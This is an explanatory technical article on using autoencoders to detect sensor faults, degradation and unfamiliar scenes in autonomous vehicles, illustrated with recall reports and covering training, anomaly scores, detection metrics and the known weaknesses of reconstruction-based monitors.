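# Autoencoder-based anomaly detection for sensor and perception failures in autonomous vehicles

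## What can go wrong between the sensor and the driving decision

Autoencoder-based anomaly detection is a way to detect, while a self-driving car is on the road, that its sensor data no longer resemble normal driving. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input to a short code and rebuilds the input from that code. Developers train it only on normal driving, so it tends to rebuild unfamiliar input badly. The size of the error can serve as an anomaly score, which should rise as the input departs from the training data. The component that computes the score, called a monitor, raises an alarm when the score passes a set threshold. The car can then switch to a fallback such as slowing, stopping safely or handing control to a driver. How much this helps depends on the type of failure, and some failures leave no trace in the sensor data.

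### From sensor to steering wheel

Many self-driving cars carry several kinds of sensor because each measures something the others miss. A camera records the colour of a traffic light and the lettering on a sign. Lidar sends out laser beams and builds a three-dimensional cloud of points from the reflections. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed, and it works through rain, fog and dust that would block a camera's view. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, calls this mix indispensable in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), though the industry has argued for years over whether cameras alone would be enough. To work out its own position, the car uses a satellite receiver and an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. Autoware, an open-source driving software project, combines their data with the result of matching the car's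 surroundings to a stored map.

Perception software turns the measurements into a description of the surroundings, which lists each object's type, position and speed, along with lanes and signals. Planning software predicts where the objects will go and picks a path and speed for the next few seconds. Control software converts that plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. Autoware's stages run in this order. For example, a pedestrian stepping off the kerb 20 metres ahead might appear as a patch of pixels in the camera image and a cluster of points in the lidar data. Perception merges the two into one object, a person walking into the lane at 1.4 metres per second. Planning extrapolates her path and chooses to slow down, and control applies the brakes. If perception misses the pedestrian, planning treats the road as empty and keeps the car driving along it, even though the planning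 software is working correctly.

Newer systems have less distinct boundaries between processing stages. The network described in Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs both objects and long lists of numbers that only later stages of the software can use. At the end of the chain, a separate safety layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that traditional safety monitors examine the system's decisions but often assume that the perception output is correct. That assumption is the reason for adding another monitor nearer the sensors.

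### Four kinds of failure

A sensor fault is a malfunction of the device or its data link. Toyota reported a clear case to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V744* (2025), which traced frozen rearview images to interruptions while an onboard computer was drawing the picture. The image could freeze for up to 1.8 seconds if the driver shifted into reverse soon after switching on the ignition and two other timings lined up. The recall covered just over a million vehicles. These images were displayed to human drivers, but the same freeze would do more harm in an input to driving software. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 25 metres in 1.8 seconds, and each frozen frame would look normal on its own.

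A fault can also depend on the scene. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V165* (2026), Ford recalled about 340,000 vehicles because an image-processing module could overload and reset while tracking many moving objects in dense traffic. When it reset, the vehicle lost the rearview image and several driver-assistance functions.

In sensor degradation, the device still works, but glare, fog, dirt or rain reduces what it can pick up. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi encountered heavy smoke that hid a fire scene with no cones around it. The car drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote operator then guided it out in reverse. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox identifies the defect as software that might fail to detect and respond to heavy smoke, and nobody reported a broken sensor. Engineers also use hardware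 to limit degradation. The newest cars from Waymo (2026) clean raindrops, grime and ice off their own cameras, with lidar and radar as backup when a camera's view is poor.

The distinction between fault and degradation matters because, broadly, a different safety standard covers each. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, and ISO 21448 deals with functions that work as designed but still fall short. In *Potential Sources of Sensor Data Anomalies for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2024) use this distinction to sort anomalies by source, but they warn that one symptom can have several sources. A washed-out image might come from low sun or from a failing chip, and an engineer could not tell which from an alarm on the image alone.

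In other cases the sensors work and the view is clear, but the scene is unusual. In Phoenix on 11 December 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup was partly in the next lane. A Waymo car came up from behind and hit it. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo attributed the collisions to a wrong prediction of the towed vehicle's motion and called such an encounter "exceptionally rare". It may be that rare for any single car, but a fleet running the same software on the same streets can have the encounter more than once in a day.

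The towed pickup is an example of an out-of-distribution input, one unlike the model's training data. The term covers foggy images as well as odd scenes. Among the odd scenes, Ferreira and colleagues distinguish objects the model has no category for, such as a dog crossing the road when the model has no category for dogs, from familiar objects in an unfamiliar state, such as an overturned truck. Some recent cases are harder to classify. NHTSA (2026) records that Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems in June 2026 because its cars could enter closed freeway construction zones and keep driving. In November Waymo issued two more recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and one over police directing traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the second followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer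 who was then briefly hidden from view. Cones and police officers are presumably common in Waymo's training data, but their meaning at that moment was unusual, and that may barely show in the pixels.

The last kind is a perception failure on an ordinary input. In May 2024 a Waymo car pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley drove into a wooden utility pole. The perception software had given the pole a low damage score, which estimates how much harm hitting it would do. The map also contributed, because it lacked a hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface. Waymo's description of the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that all had to hold at once, but the pole itself was an ordinary object on an American street.

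Some failures start even later, when the car decides how to respond to what it has detected. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a 40 mph road detected floodwater that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove on. An alarm about unusual input would have added little, because the software had already detected the water. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo's interim remedy, which was to exclude more of the conditions in which its cars risk meeting a flooded, higher-speed road. This narrowed the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which engineers design a driving system. The domain can still include scenes unlike those in the training data. Waymo's cars were allowed on the street with the tow truck, for example, although the scene was unlike anything the software could handle.

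### What the input can reveal

This type of monitor computes its score only from sensor data. The view of the Phoenix pole would have scored much like the view of any other pole in an alley, including those that Waymo's cars had passed without trouble, so no threshold could have separated them. An input monitor can therefore catch only faults, degradation and unfamiliar scenes, and it will miss some of those.

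Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured how many of an image classifier's errors a perfect detector of unfamiliar pictures would catch. They tested classifiers on a mix of familiar and unfamiliar pictures, and used the known labels to simulate a detector that flags every unfamiliar picture and no familiar one. When the unfamiliar pictures showed categories absent from training, the median share of errors caught was below 93 percent. The figures were worse for blurred, brightened or maliciously altered pictures. The test sets contained many unfamiliar pictures, and the pictures were small photographs of things like frogs and trucks, not road scenes. On a road, nearly all input is familiar, so a larger share of the errors would probably occur on familiar input, and even a perfect detector would miss more of them.

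Unusual inputs also do not always cause failures. When the same group brightened test photographs step by step, one classifier's accuracy fell from 94 percent to 80, then 55, then 38. At the 80 percent step, an alarm on every picture would be unnecessary four times out of five. Researchers have to choose where in that series "out of distribution" begins. Guérin and colleagues therefore want monitors to be judged by the model errors they catch, and *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses the same criterion. This is sensible for comparing monitors, but a blinded camera should arguably trigger an alarm before the car's perception system makes its first mistake.

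### Why the training data contain only normal driving

Training a network on labelled examples of every failure would be more direct, but nobody can list every failure. Waymo concedes, after more than 200 million driverless miles, that finding every edge case on the road is impossible. Failures also come from combinations of conditions. The pole collision happened only because four conditions occurred together, and twenty yes-or-no conditions allow more than a million combinations.

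Even a known fault can be hard to record. Ford's engineers studied the module resets using simulation, test drives and warranty data. They reproduced a reset, but not consistently. Simulation provides more examples of rare events, and Waymo relies on it heavily, but a simulator can produce only the kinds of problems its builders made possible.

A developer who retrains the perception software also has to work out the failure labels again. Guérin and colleagues stress that which inputs count as failures depends on the particular network, because different networks get different inputs wrong.

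Normal driving, by contrast, is abundant, and developers don't have to list its cases. They therefore usually fit the monitor to normal data alone and treat large departures from those data as suspect, an approach known as one-class classification. This training doesn't teach the monitor to distinguish harmless anomalies from lethal ones. The normal data are also not perfectly clean. One of the classifiers that Guérin and colleagues used misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Leaving such images out when fitting a simple monitor raised the average share of errors it caught from 0.75 to 0.77, at nearly the same precision.

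### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a car drives for 100,000 seconds, about 28 hours, and the monitor classifies each one-second window as normal or anomalous. Anomalies occur in 100 of the windows. The counts below are invented.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anomalous windows | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Normal windows | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

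The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of anomalies that set off an alarm, here 90 percent (90 of 100). The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of normal windows that set off an alarm, here 1 percent (999 of 99,900). Despite these seemingly good rates, precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is only about 8 percent (90 of 1,089). A car that braked at every alarm would brake unnecessarily about every 100 seconds.

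The cause is the rarity of anomalies, since 1 percent of a huge number of normal windows swamps 90 percent of a tiny number of anomalous ones. If $p$ is the share of windows that are anomalous, $D$ the detection rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{pD}{pD+(1-p)F}.$$

On a test set that is half anomalies, the same monitor with the same two rates would reach a precision of 99 percent, so published precision figures mean little without the share of anomalies in the test data. For half the alarms in the table to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 percent to about 0.09 percent. Accuracy isn't a useful measure either, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right in 99.9 percent of windows.

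Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. The AUROC is the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous window scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one (ties count half), so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. The table gives one point on the curve, which places the AUROC between 0.89 and 0.999. Because the AUROC does not depend on how rare anomalies are, a monitor with a score in that range can still be wrong in eleven alarms out of twelve.

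Detection delay, the time from the start of an anomaly to the alarm, cannot be calculated from the table. Suppose the 100 anomalous windows came from ten incidents of ten seconds each, and the monitor missed ten windows, giving a detection rate of 90 percent. The misses might be the first second of every incident, so the monitor caught all ten incidents a second late, and a car at 50 km/h travelled 14 metres further before each alarm. Or they might be one whole incident that never set off an alarm.

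## Training an autoencoder on normal driving

In the early 1990s, researchers were already using reconstruction error to judge a self-driving vehicle's reliability, and the basic method has changed little since. The range of driving that counts as normal depends on which drives the developers choose for training and how much detail the network can store.

### From ALVINN to separate monitors

ALVINN was a small neural network that steered Carnegie Mellon University's Navlab test vehicle using 30-by-32-pixel camera images. In *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* (1993), Pomerleau added a second set of outputs, one for each pixel, and trained the network both to steer and to reproduce its input image. Training took about three minutes, while a person drove a quarter to half a mile. The network had too few hidden units (the internal values between input and output) to store every detail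 of an image, so they came to encode what recurred in the training images, such as the position of road edges and lane markings. The reconstruction got worse on a road with a different number of lanes from the training road.

Pomerleau tested this on a quarter-mile stretch that began as a one-lane path, like the training road, and became a two-lane street. He measured steering error at each point by comparing the network's steering with a person's. Reconstruction error and steering error were strongly correlated (0.92), but the result comes from a single stretch of road and may be partly due to both errors jumping where the second lane began.

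He also compared a network trained on one-lane roads with one trained on two-lane roads. Each had low reconstruction error on its own type of road and high error on the other, so the vehicle could run several networks at once and steer with the one that reconstructed the image best. It drove on one-, two- and four-lane roads this way, at up to 30 mph.

Pomerleau worried that reconstruction would fill the hidden units with details irrelevant to steering, although he saw no such harm in his tests. A separate autoencoder avoids the problem. Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, used an autoencoder to decide when a robot should trust its navigation network. In hallway tests, the robot drove 50 percent faster than a cautious baseline in familiar surroundings and went back to cautious behaviour in unfamiliar ones. Chen, Yoon and Shao (2019)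 report in *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning* that Richter and Roy warned that comparing images pixel by pixel would work less well on real roads, where scenes vary more.

### Choosing and preparing the data

Developers first decide which drives count as normal. In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco and Calzana (2019) tested a monitor called SelfOracle in a driving simulator. For normal driving, they recorded ten laps on each of three tracks at no more than 30 mph, which produced 124,638 images. In *DeepGuard*, Hussain, Ali and Hong (2021) collected 120,624 images in the same simulator, all in sunny conditions.

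Image counts overstate the variety of driving data. At 30 mph and 12 images per second, a car moves only about 1.1 metres between images, so neighbouring images are nearly identical. If a developer assigns images to the training and test sets at random, the test set will contain near-copies of training images, and the test results will overstate the autoencoder's performance. Assigning each drive entirely to one set avoids this.

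For preprocessing, Chen and colleagues used images of 60 by 160 pixels, converted them to greyscale and scaled the brightness values to between 0 and 1. This leaves 9,600 numbers per image, whereas a full-colour camera image can have millions. However, a greyscale monitor cannot detect a colour fault, and a distant pedestrian may vanish when the image shrinks. The car has to apply exactly the same steps on the road, including the same scaling. Yong and Brintrup (2022), in *Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?*, calculated the scaling for their sensor data from the training set alone, so that the test data could not influence it.

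Many developers add altered copies of their images to the training data. Stocco and Calzana altered 60 percent of their images, for example by flipping them, shifting them or changing their brightness. This should reduce false alarms about harmless variation. But the network also learns to reconstruct such changes, so a monitor trained on darkened images will probably react less when a camera underexposes images.

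### Compressing, rebuilding and measuring the error

An autoencoder consists of an encoder $f$, which turns an input $x$ into a latent code $z=f(x)$, and a decoder $g$, which turns the code into a rebuilt input $x'=g(z)$. The network that Chen and colleagues built passes 9,600 input values through layers of 64, 16 and 64 units, and its output layer produces 9,600 values again. The 16 values in the middle layer, called the bottleneck, are the code, which is 600 times smaller than the input. The network has about 1.24 million adjustable weights, nearly all of them connecting the input to the first hidden layer or the last hidden layer to the output.

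Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, usually the mean squared error:

$$L(x,x')=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-x'_i)^2.$$

Here $x_i$ is one input value, $x'_i$ is its rebuilt version, and $n$ is the number of values. For a colour image, $n$ is width times height times three colour channels. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so one pixel that is off by 0.5 counts as much as 25 pixels each off by 0.1. Averaging over the whole image reduces the effect of errors on small objects. If an object covers 1 percent of the image and every pixel in it is off by 0.5, it adds as much to the loss as an error of 0.05 in every pixel of the image.

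Training with squared error also tends to produce blurry reconstructions. When the code leaves the exact position of an edge uncertain, a smooth average of the possible positions gives a lower error than a sharp edge in the wrong place. Chen and colleagues found that reconstructions of familiar road images were as blurry as those of unfamiliar ones, which made the two hard to tell apart. They separated them more clearly by training on maps of the pixels that influenced the steering network and replacing squared error with a measure of structural similarity.

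At the start, the weights are random and the output is noise. The training program takes a batch of 32 images and calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process with the next batch. Nobody has to label the images, because each input is its own target.

Developers set aside some normal drives and track the error on them to decide when to stop training. If this error starts rising while the training error still falls, the network is memorising particular images rather than learning patterns that carry over to new drives. Developers need further normal drives for the calibration set, which they use to set the threshold, and for the final test. Anomalies belong only in the test set. Yong and Brintrup did this with their sensor data, training on 70 percent of the normal examples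 and testing on the other 30 percent together with all the anomalies.

### Two speed sensors and one number

The smallest useful autoencoder needs no images. Suppose a car measures its speed in metres per second from its wheels ($w$) and from GPS ($g$). The encoder compresses the two readings to their average, $z=(w+g)/2$, and the decoder uses that average as the rebuilt value of both. The mean squared error is then

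$$L=\frac{(w-z)^2+(g-z)^2}{2}=\left(\frac{w-g}{2}\right)^2.$$

| Wheel speed | GPS speed | Code | Mean squared error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20.0 | 20.2 | 20.1 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two readings in the first pair differ only by ordinary measurement noise. In the second pair, GPS has failed, and the reconstruction error is 10,000 times larger. In the last pair, both sensors wrongly read 0 while the car is moving, perhaps because they share a power supply. The autoencoder reconstructs these readings perfectly, as it would two readings of 500.

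The code can represent any pair of equal readings, including impossible ones, so the error measures only how far the sensors disagree. Large autoencoders can have the same weakness. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that linear autoencoders, which use only weighted sums like this average, can perfectly rebuild anomalies that lie far from all normal data. Its experiments connect this failure to non-linear autoencoders on tabular data and real images. A check on the code could catch the impossible 500 but not the 0, because standing still is normal. To catch the 0, the monitor needs other information, such as the speed a moment earlier.

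### What different designs can learn

In a fully connected network, each unit in the first layer receives every pixel, so each first-layer unit in the network of Chen and colleagues has 9,600 input weights. The network can learn relations between distant parts of the picture, such as a bright sky and a bright road, but it has to learn a lane marking separately for each place where the marking can appear.

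A convolutional network slides small filters across the image. A 3-by-3-pixel filter needs only nine weights for a greyscale image and responds to the same edge anywhere in the picture, so the network learns local shapes and textures efficiently. However, an overturned truck also consists of familiar edges, so the network may reconstruct it well and the monitor may miss it.

Neither design can detect a frozen camera if it processes one image at a time. A sequence-based network can learn how scenes change. Stocco and Calzana's version predicts the current image from several preceding ones, and the monitor uses the prediction error in place of a reconstruction error. If the picture freezes while the car is moving, the prediction will show the road further along and the error should rise. After a few frozen frames, though, the input looks like the view from a parked car, and the error may fall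 again.

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), which can use any of these layer types. Its encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes, with a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each of the $J$ numbers in the code. During training, the program draws a random code from that distribution and the decoder rebuilds the input from it. With squared error as the reconstruction term, training minimises

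$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z|x)}\big[L(x,g(z))\big]+\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\left(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-\log\sigma_j^2-1\right).$$

The first term is the average reconstruction error over codes drawn from $q(z|x)$, the encoder's distribution for input $x$. Kingma and Welling found that one draw per image was enough with batches of about 100. Each draw is $z_j=\mu_j+\sigma_j\varepsilon_j$, where $\varepsilon_j$ is noise drawn from a standard normal distribution. Keeping the noise separate from $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ lets the program calculate how changes to them would affect the loss.

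The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a chosen prior, here a standard normal distribution. It is zero when $\mu_j=0$ and $\sigma_j=1$. Moving a mean from 0 to 3 adds 4.5, and shrinking a standard deviation from 1 to 0.1 adds about 1.8, so the encoder can place an image far from the centre, or give it a precise code, only if the reconstruction improves enough to offset the increase. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. *Balancing reconstruction error and Kullback-Leibler divergence in Variational Autoencoders* (2020) explains that $\lambda$ can be understood as the amount of random variation that the model assumes in the pixels. If $\lambda$ is too large, the encoder outputs nearly the same distribution for every image and the decoder produces an average scene. If it is very small, the VAE behaves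 much like an ordinary autoencoder.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is attractive for monitoring because it places the codes of normal driving in a known region, so the code can contribute to the anomaly score. A VAE's reconstruction error alone does not always detect anomalies better than an ordinary autoencoder's. In one test, Yong and Brintrup trained autoencoders on small photographs of animals and vehicles and used photographs of house numbers as anomalies. An ordinary autoencoder with a narrow code reached an AUROC of 0.686, while the VAE reached 0.398, which is worse than chance. The VAE usually reconstructed the house numbers more accurately than the pictures it had trained on, probably because house numbers are plainer. A network with a single hidden layer performed about as well as the VAE in Stocco and Calzana's simulated drives.

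### How wide the code should be

The usual argument for a bottleneck is that a network whose code is as large as its input can in principle copy everything. With a two-number code for the speed sensors, the network could store both readings, rebuild (20, 0) exactly and never raise an alarm.

A code that is too narrow causes the opposite problem, a high error on normal readings. Suppose the same one-number autoencoder receives the speeds of the left and right wheels. When a car with wheels 1.6 metres apart takes a bend with a radius of 20 metres at 5 metres per second, its wheel speeds are 4.8 and 5.2 metres per second. The error is 0.04, four times that of the normal speed readings in the table, although nothing is wrong. The network needs a second number to represent turning. Without it, ordinary bends set off alarms, or developers raise the threshold and miss small faults.

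Yong and Brintrup tested whether removing the bottleneck ruins detection. They widened the code to as much as twice the input size for images and ten times for other data. They also tried skip connections, which carry information from encoder layers directly to the decoder, bypassing the code. Most of these networks still detected anomalies. In the house-number test, the best AUROC was 0.696 with a bottleneck and 0.849 without one. Skip connections accounted for most of the gain, since widening the code alone raised the ordinary autoencoder's AUROC only from 0.686 to 0.692. In a test of clothing images against handwritten digits, however, skip connections lowered the ordinary autoencoder's AUROC from 0.986 to 0.912.

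None of these tests used road scenes, so they do not establish how wide a driving monitor's network should be. They do show that a wide network does not necessarily learn to copy its input. Yong and Brintrup suggest that non-linear layers and the training procedure hinder copying. Bouman and Heskes show that compression does not guarantee a large error on anomalies. Developers therefore have to try several widths and measure the error on unseen normal drives and on some known faults. Error on normal drives alone is not enough to choose a width, because a network that copied everything would have the lowest error.

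### Faults in the training data and gaps in it

The recordings usually contain some anomalies. Squared error gives them a large influence, since a single (20, 0) reading adds as much to the total loss as 10,000 normal readings with an error of 0.01. A one-number linear code can barely adapt to such failures, but a larger network can learn to represent them if they recur, and a lost GPS signal would then look normal. Repeated faults are therefore more harmful than random glitches. If the recording car had a scratch on its lens, every training image would contain the scratch and the autoencoder would learn to reproduce it.

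Developers can look for faulty images in the training data by training once, inspecting the images with the highest reconstruction errors, removing the faulty ones and training again. Removing high-error images automatically is risky because a rare but legitimate scene, such as the inside of a tunnel, can have as high an error as a faulty image. Deleting tunnel images would lead to false alarms in tunnels.

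Leaving a whole normal condition out of the training data has the same effect on a larger scale. *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* (Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang, 2021) describes earlier work in which an autoencoder trained on daytime driving identified night scenes as novel. Hussain and colleagues trained only on sunny driving and saw the error rise in rain, fog and snow. A warning at dusk is correct if the driving software was also trained only in daylight, but if the software drives well at night and night is part of its operational design domain, the monitor will raise false alarms all night. The monitor's training data should therefore cover the conditions that the driving software can handle.

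Adding night drives may not be enough if they make up only 2 percent of the images, because the loss then depends almost entirely on daytime scenes. Developers can show the network night images more often or train a separate autoencoder for night, as Pomerleau used separate networks for different roads. But a broader training set also makes more inputs easy to reconstruct, and a network that has learned dark streets may accurately reconstruct the dark images from a failing camera.

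Even if the training data covered all lighting and weather, the reconstruction error would still miss some anomalies. Rausch and colleagues point out that two pictures of a zebra crossing can look almost the same even though the car must stop for pedestrians in only one of them. They trained autoencoders on seven of the ten handwritten digits and tested them on the other three and on letters. An ordinary autoencoder missed significantly more of the novel images than versions redesigned to take the meaning of the digits into account. The test used only pictures of single characters, but the same problem should arise with images of roads.

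### How retraining changes what counts as normal

Developers retrain a monitor when the car gets a new camera or enters a new region. Richter and Roy's robot could gather training data while driving cautiously in unfamiliar places, so that they become familiar. Rausch and colleagues propose recording the data behind each alarm for further development. After retraining, inputs that once set off alarms may no longer do so. The typical reconstruction error also changes, so developers have to set the threshold again.

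Retraining can make a fault part of what the autoencoder learns as normal driving. Suppose a wheel sensor reads 10 percent too high, so that a car travelling at 20 metres per second reports (22, 20). The original autoencoder gives this pair an error of 1. If developers retrain on drives with the faulty sensor, the best one-number linear code will rebuild every pair in the ratio 1.1 to 1. The faulty pair then has an error of 0, while the correct readings (20, 20) have an error of about 0.9, so repairing the sensor would set off the alarm.

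A fault that develops slowly is harder to notice, because each round of retraining can lead the autoencoder to treat a little more of it as normal. Developers can guard against this by testing every new version of the monitor on a fixed set of recordings from sensors they have checked, and on recordings of known faults.

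## Turning a reconstruction into an anomaly score

An autoencoder outputs a whole image, but the monitor needs a single score to compare with the threshold. Developers can calculate this score from the pixels, the latent code or the internal values of a second network. Each type of score misses different anomalies, and several tend to be low for simple images, such as dark or foggy ones, even when those images are very unfamiliar.

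### Pixel error and error maps

The simplest score adds up the squared differences between the input and its reconstruction:

$$s(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-x'_i)^2.$$

*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of anomaly detectors for systems that learn by trial and error, scores its autoencoder this way. Dividing by $n$ gives the mean squared error, which puts frames of the same size in the same order. *OOD-RL-Bench* warns against reading the error as a calibrated probability of abnormality. A frame with an error of 0.02 isn't twice as likely to be anomalous as one with 0.01, and an error of 0.02 might be ordinary on a tree-lined street and extreme on an empty motorway.

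Before adding up the errors, the monitor can keep them in place as an error map. For a colour image, the value at row $u$ and column $v$ is the average over the three colour channels $c$:

$$e(u,v)=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{c}(x_{u,v,c}-x'_{u,v,c})^2.$$

If a mattress is on the road and the decoder fills that area with plain asphalt, the error map has a bright patch in the shape of the mattress. The location is only approximate because, in most autoencoders, every output pixel depends on the same short code. An unfamiliar object can alter that code and spoil the reconstruction elsewhere in the frame. Leaves and sharp edges also appear bright in normal frames because the reconstructions are blurry.

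Averaging over all the pixels in a frame dilutes the errors on a small object, so ordinary variation between frames can hide them. Feng, Ng and Easwaran (2021), in *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications*, shrank driving footage to 120 by 160 pixels, or 19,200 per frame. Suppose a tyre on the road covers 10 by 10 of those pixels, each with a squared error of 0.25. The tyre adds 100 × 0.25 / 19,200, or about 0.0013, to the frame's mean error. If ordinary scenery makes the mean vary between 0.008 and 0.012, a frame that would score 0.009 without the tyre scores about 0.010 with it, which is still within the normal range.

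The monitor could instead average the error within every 10-by-10 window and use the highest average, which would be 0.25 for the tyre. But a frame of this size has 16,761 windows, and a badly reconstructed tree in any of them can cause a false alarm. Using the error of the single worst pixel is riskier still, since one glint of sunlight would be enough to cause a false alarm. The whole-frame average works better for fog or a dirty lens, which affect most of the frame, so a monitor may need both this average and the highest window average.

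The same issue affects measures of how well an error map locates anomalies. If every pixel counts equally, one lorry outweighs dozens of tyres. *AD4AD* (Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes a measure that gives each anomalous region the same weight, regardless of size.

### Reconstruction probability

A VAE's decoder can output a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each pixel as well as a value $x'_i$, and so define a probability density $p(x|z)$ for the input given a code. Jinwon An and Sungzoon Cho proposed a score based on this density in 2015 and named it reconstruction probability. The monitor draws $K$ codes from the encoder's distribution and averages the result:

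$$s(x)=-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p(x|z_k).$$

The minus sign makes the score rise for unlikely inputs. With a normal distribution for each pixel, one pixel contributes

$$\frac{(x_i-x'_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}+\log\sigma_i+\text{constant}.$$

The first term gives less weight to errors in parts of the scene that are hard to predict. An error of 0.1 in a patch of leaves with $\sigma_i=0.1$ adds 0.5 to the term, while the same error on smooth asphalt with $\sigma_i=0.02$ adds 12.5.

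Many implementations lose this advantage by fixing every standard deviation at 1. As Feng and colleagues show, the negative log-probability is then $n/2$ times the mean squared error plus a constant, so both scores rank reconstructions in the same order. Drawing several codes still shows how much the error varies between draws. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) calculates a separate squared error for each draw and compares it with errors on a calibration set.

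### Distance in the latent code

The Kullback–Leibler term in a VAE's training loss can also serve as an anomaly score, $s(x)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))$. It measures how far the encoder's distribution for input $x$ is from the prior $p(z)$, and the monitor can compute it without running the decoder.

With the two speed sensors from the previous section, a score based on the code could catch the impossible readings (500, 500), which reconstruction error misses. But it would miss the GPS failure, because the readings (20, 0) have the code 10, the same as a healthy car travelling at 10 metres per second. Reconstruction error catches that failure, so the two kinds of score complement each other.

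The prior is only an assumption about where normal codes lie. A developer can instead measure the mean $m$ and covariance matrix $C$ of the codes from normal drives and score a new code $z$ by its Mahalanobis distance, $\sqrt{(z-m)^\top C^{-1}(z-m)}$, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where normal codes vary little. Neither score is guaranteed to be high for unfamiliar images, because the autoencoder is trained only on normal images and nothing in training forces other images to have different codes.

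Deep support vector data description (deep SVDD) drops reconstruction altogether. A network $\phi$ with weights $W$ learns to map all normal inputs close to a fixed centre $c$. As Cai and Koutsoukos describe it, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\phi(x_i;W)-c\|^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\ell}\|W^{\ell}\|_F^2,$$

where $n$ is here the number of training images and the second term keeps the weights of each layer $\ell$ small. The anomaly score of a new input is its squared distance from the centre, $\|\phi(x;W)-c\|^2$.

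This training can produce a network that outputs $c$ for every input, which gives almost no loss but also gives every anomaly a score of zero. A layer could do this if its weights were all zero and its bias (a constant term) were $c$, so deep SVDD networks leave out bias terms. They also avoid activation functions with an upper or lower limit, which can get stuck at a constant output. Cai and Koutsoukos first trained an ordinary autoencoder, copied its encoder, set $c$ to the encoder's average output on the training images, and then trained with the new loss.

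Unlike an autoencoder, a deep SVDD network trains directly for a task close to anomaly detection. However, it provides no error map, and it has to place data from all normal driving, from sunny motorways to dark side streets, near one point in its feature space. It may therefore discard details that would have revealed an anomaly.

### Why unfamiliar images can score as normal

Reconstruction scores work only if the autoencoder reconstructs unfamiliar input poorly, which it doesn't always do. The previous section described Bouman and Heskes's proof for linear networks. They also trained a convolutional autoencoder with a two-number code on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s. By searching the space of codes, they found one whose decoded image resembled none of the three digits. When they fed this image back in, the network reconstructed it with an error of 0.014, whereas the lowest error on any training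 image was 8.47.

They had to search for that image, and a camera might never produce its equivalent. But such regions appeared with some random starting weights and not others, and sometimes vanished after one pass through the training data and returned after the next. A developer can't rule them out by checking the reconstruction error on normal drives. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for well-reconstructed anomalies before relying on a network, although the search gets harder as the latent code gets longer.

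More troublingly, a model can assign higher likelihood to images unlike its training data than to new images of the kind it was trained on. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Glow calculates the exact likelihood of an image, which is the probability density that the model assigns to it. They compared new CIFAR-10 photographs with images from SVHN, a set of house numbers. Measured in bits per value, where a lower figure means a more likely image, the photographs averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Over the 3,072 values in an image, the gap adds up to about 3,300 bits in favour of the house numbers.

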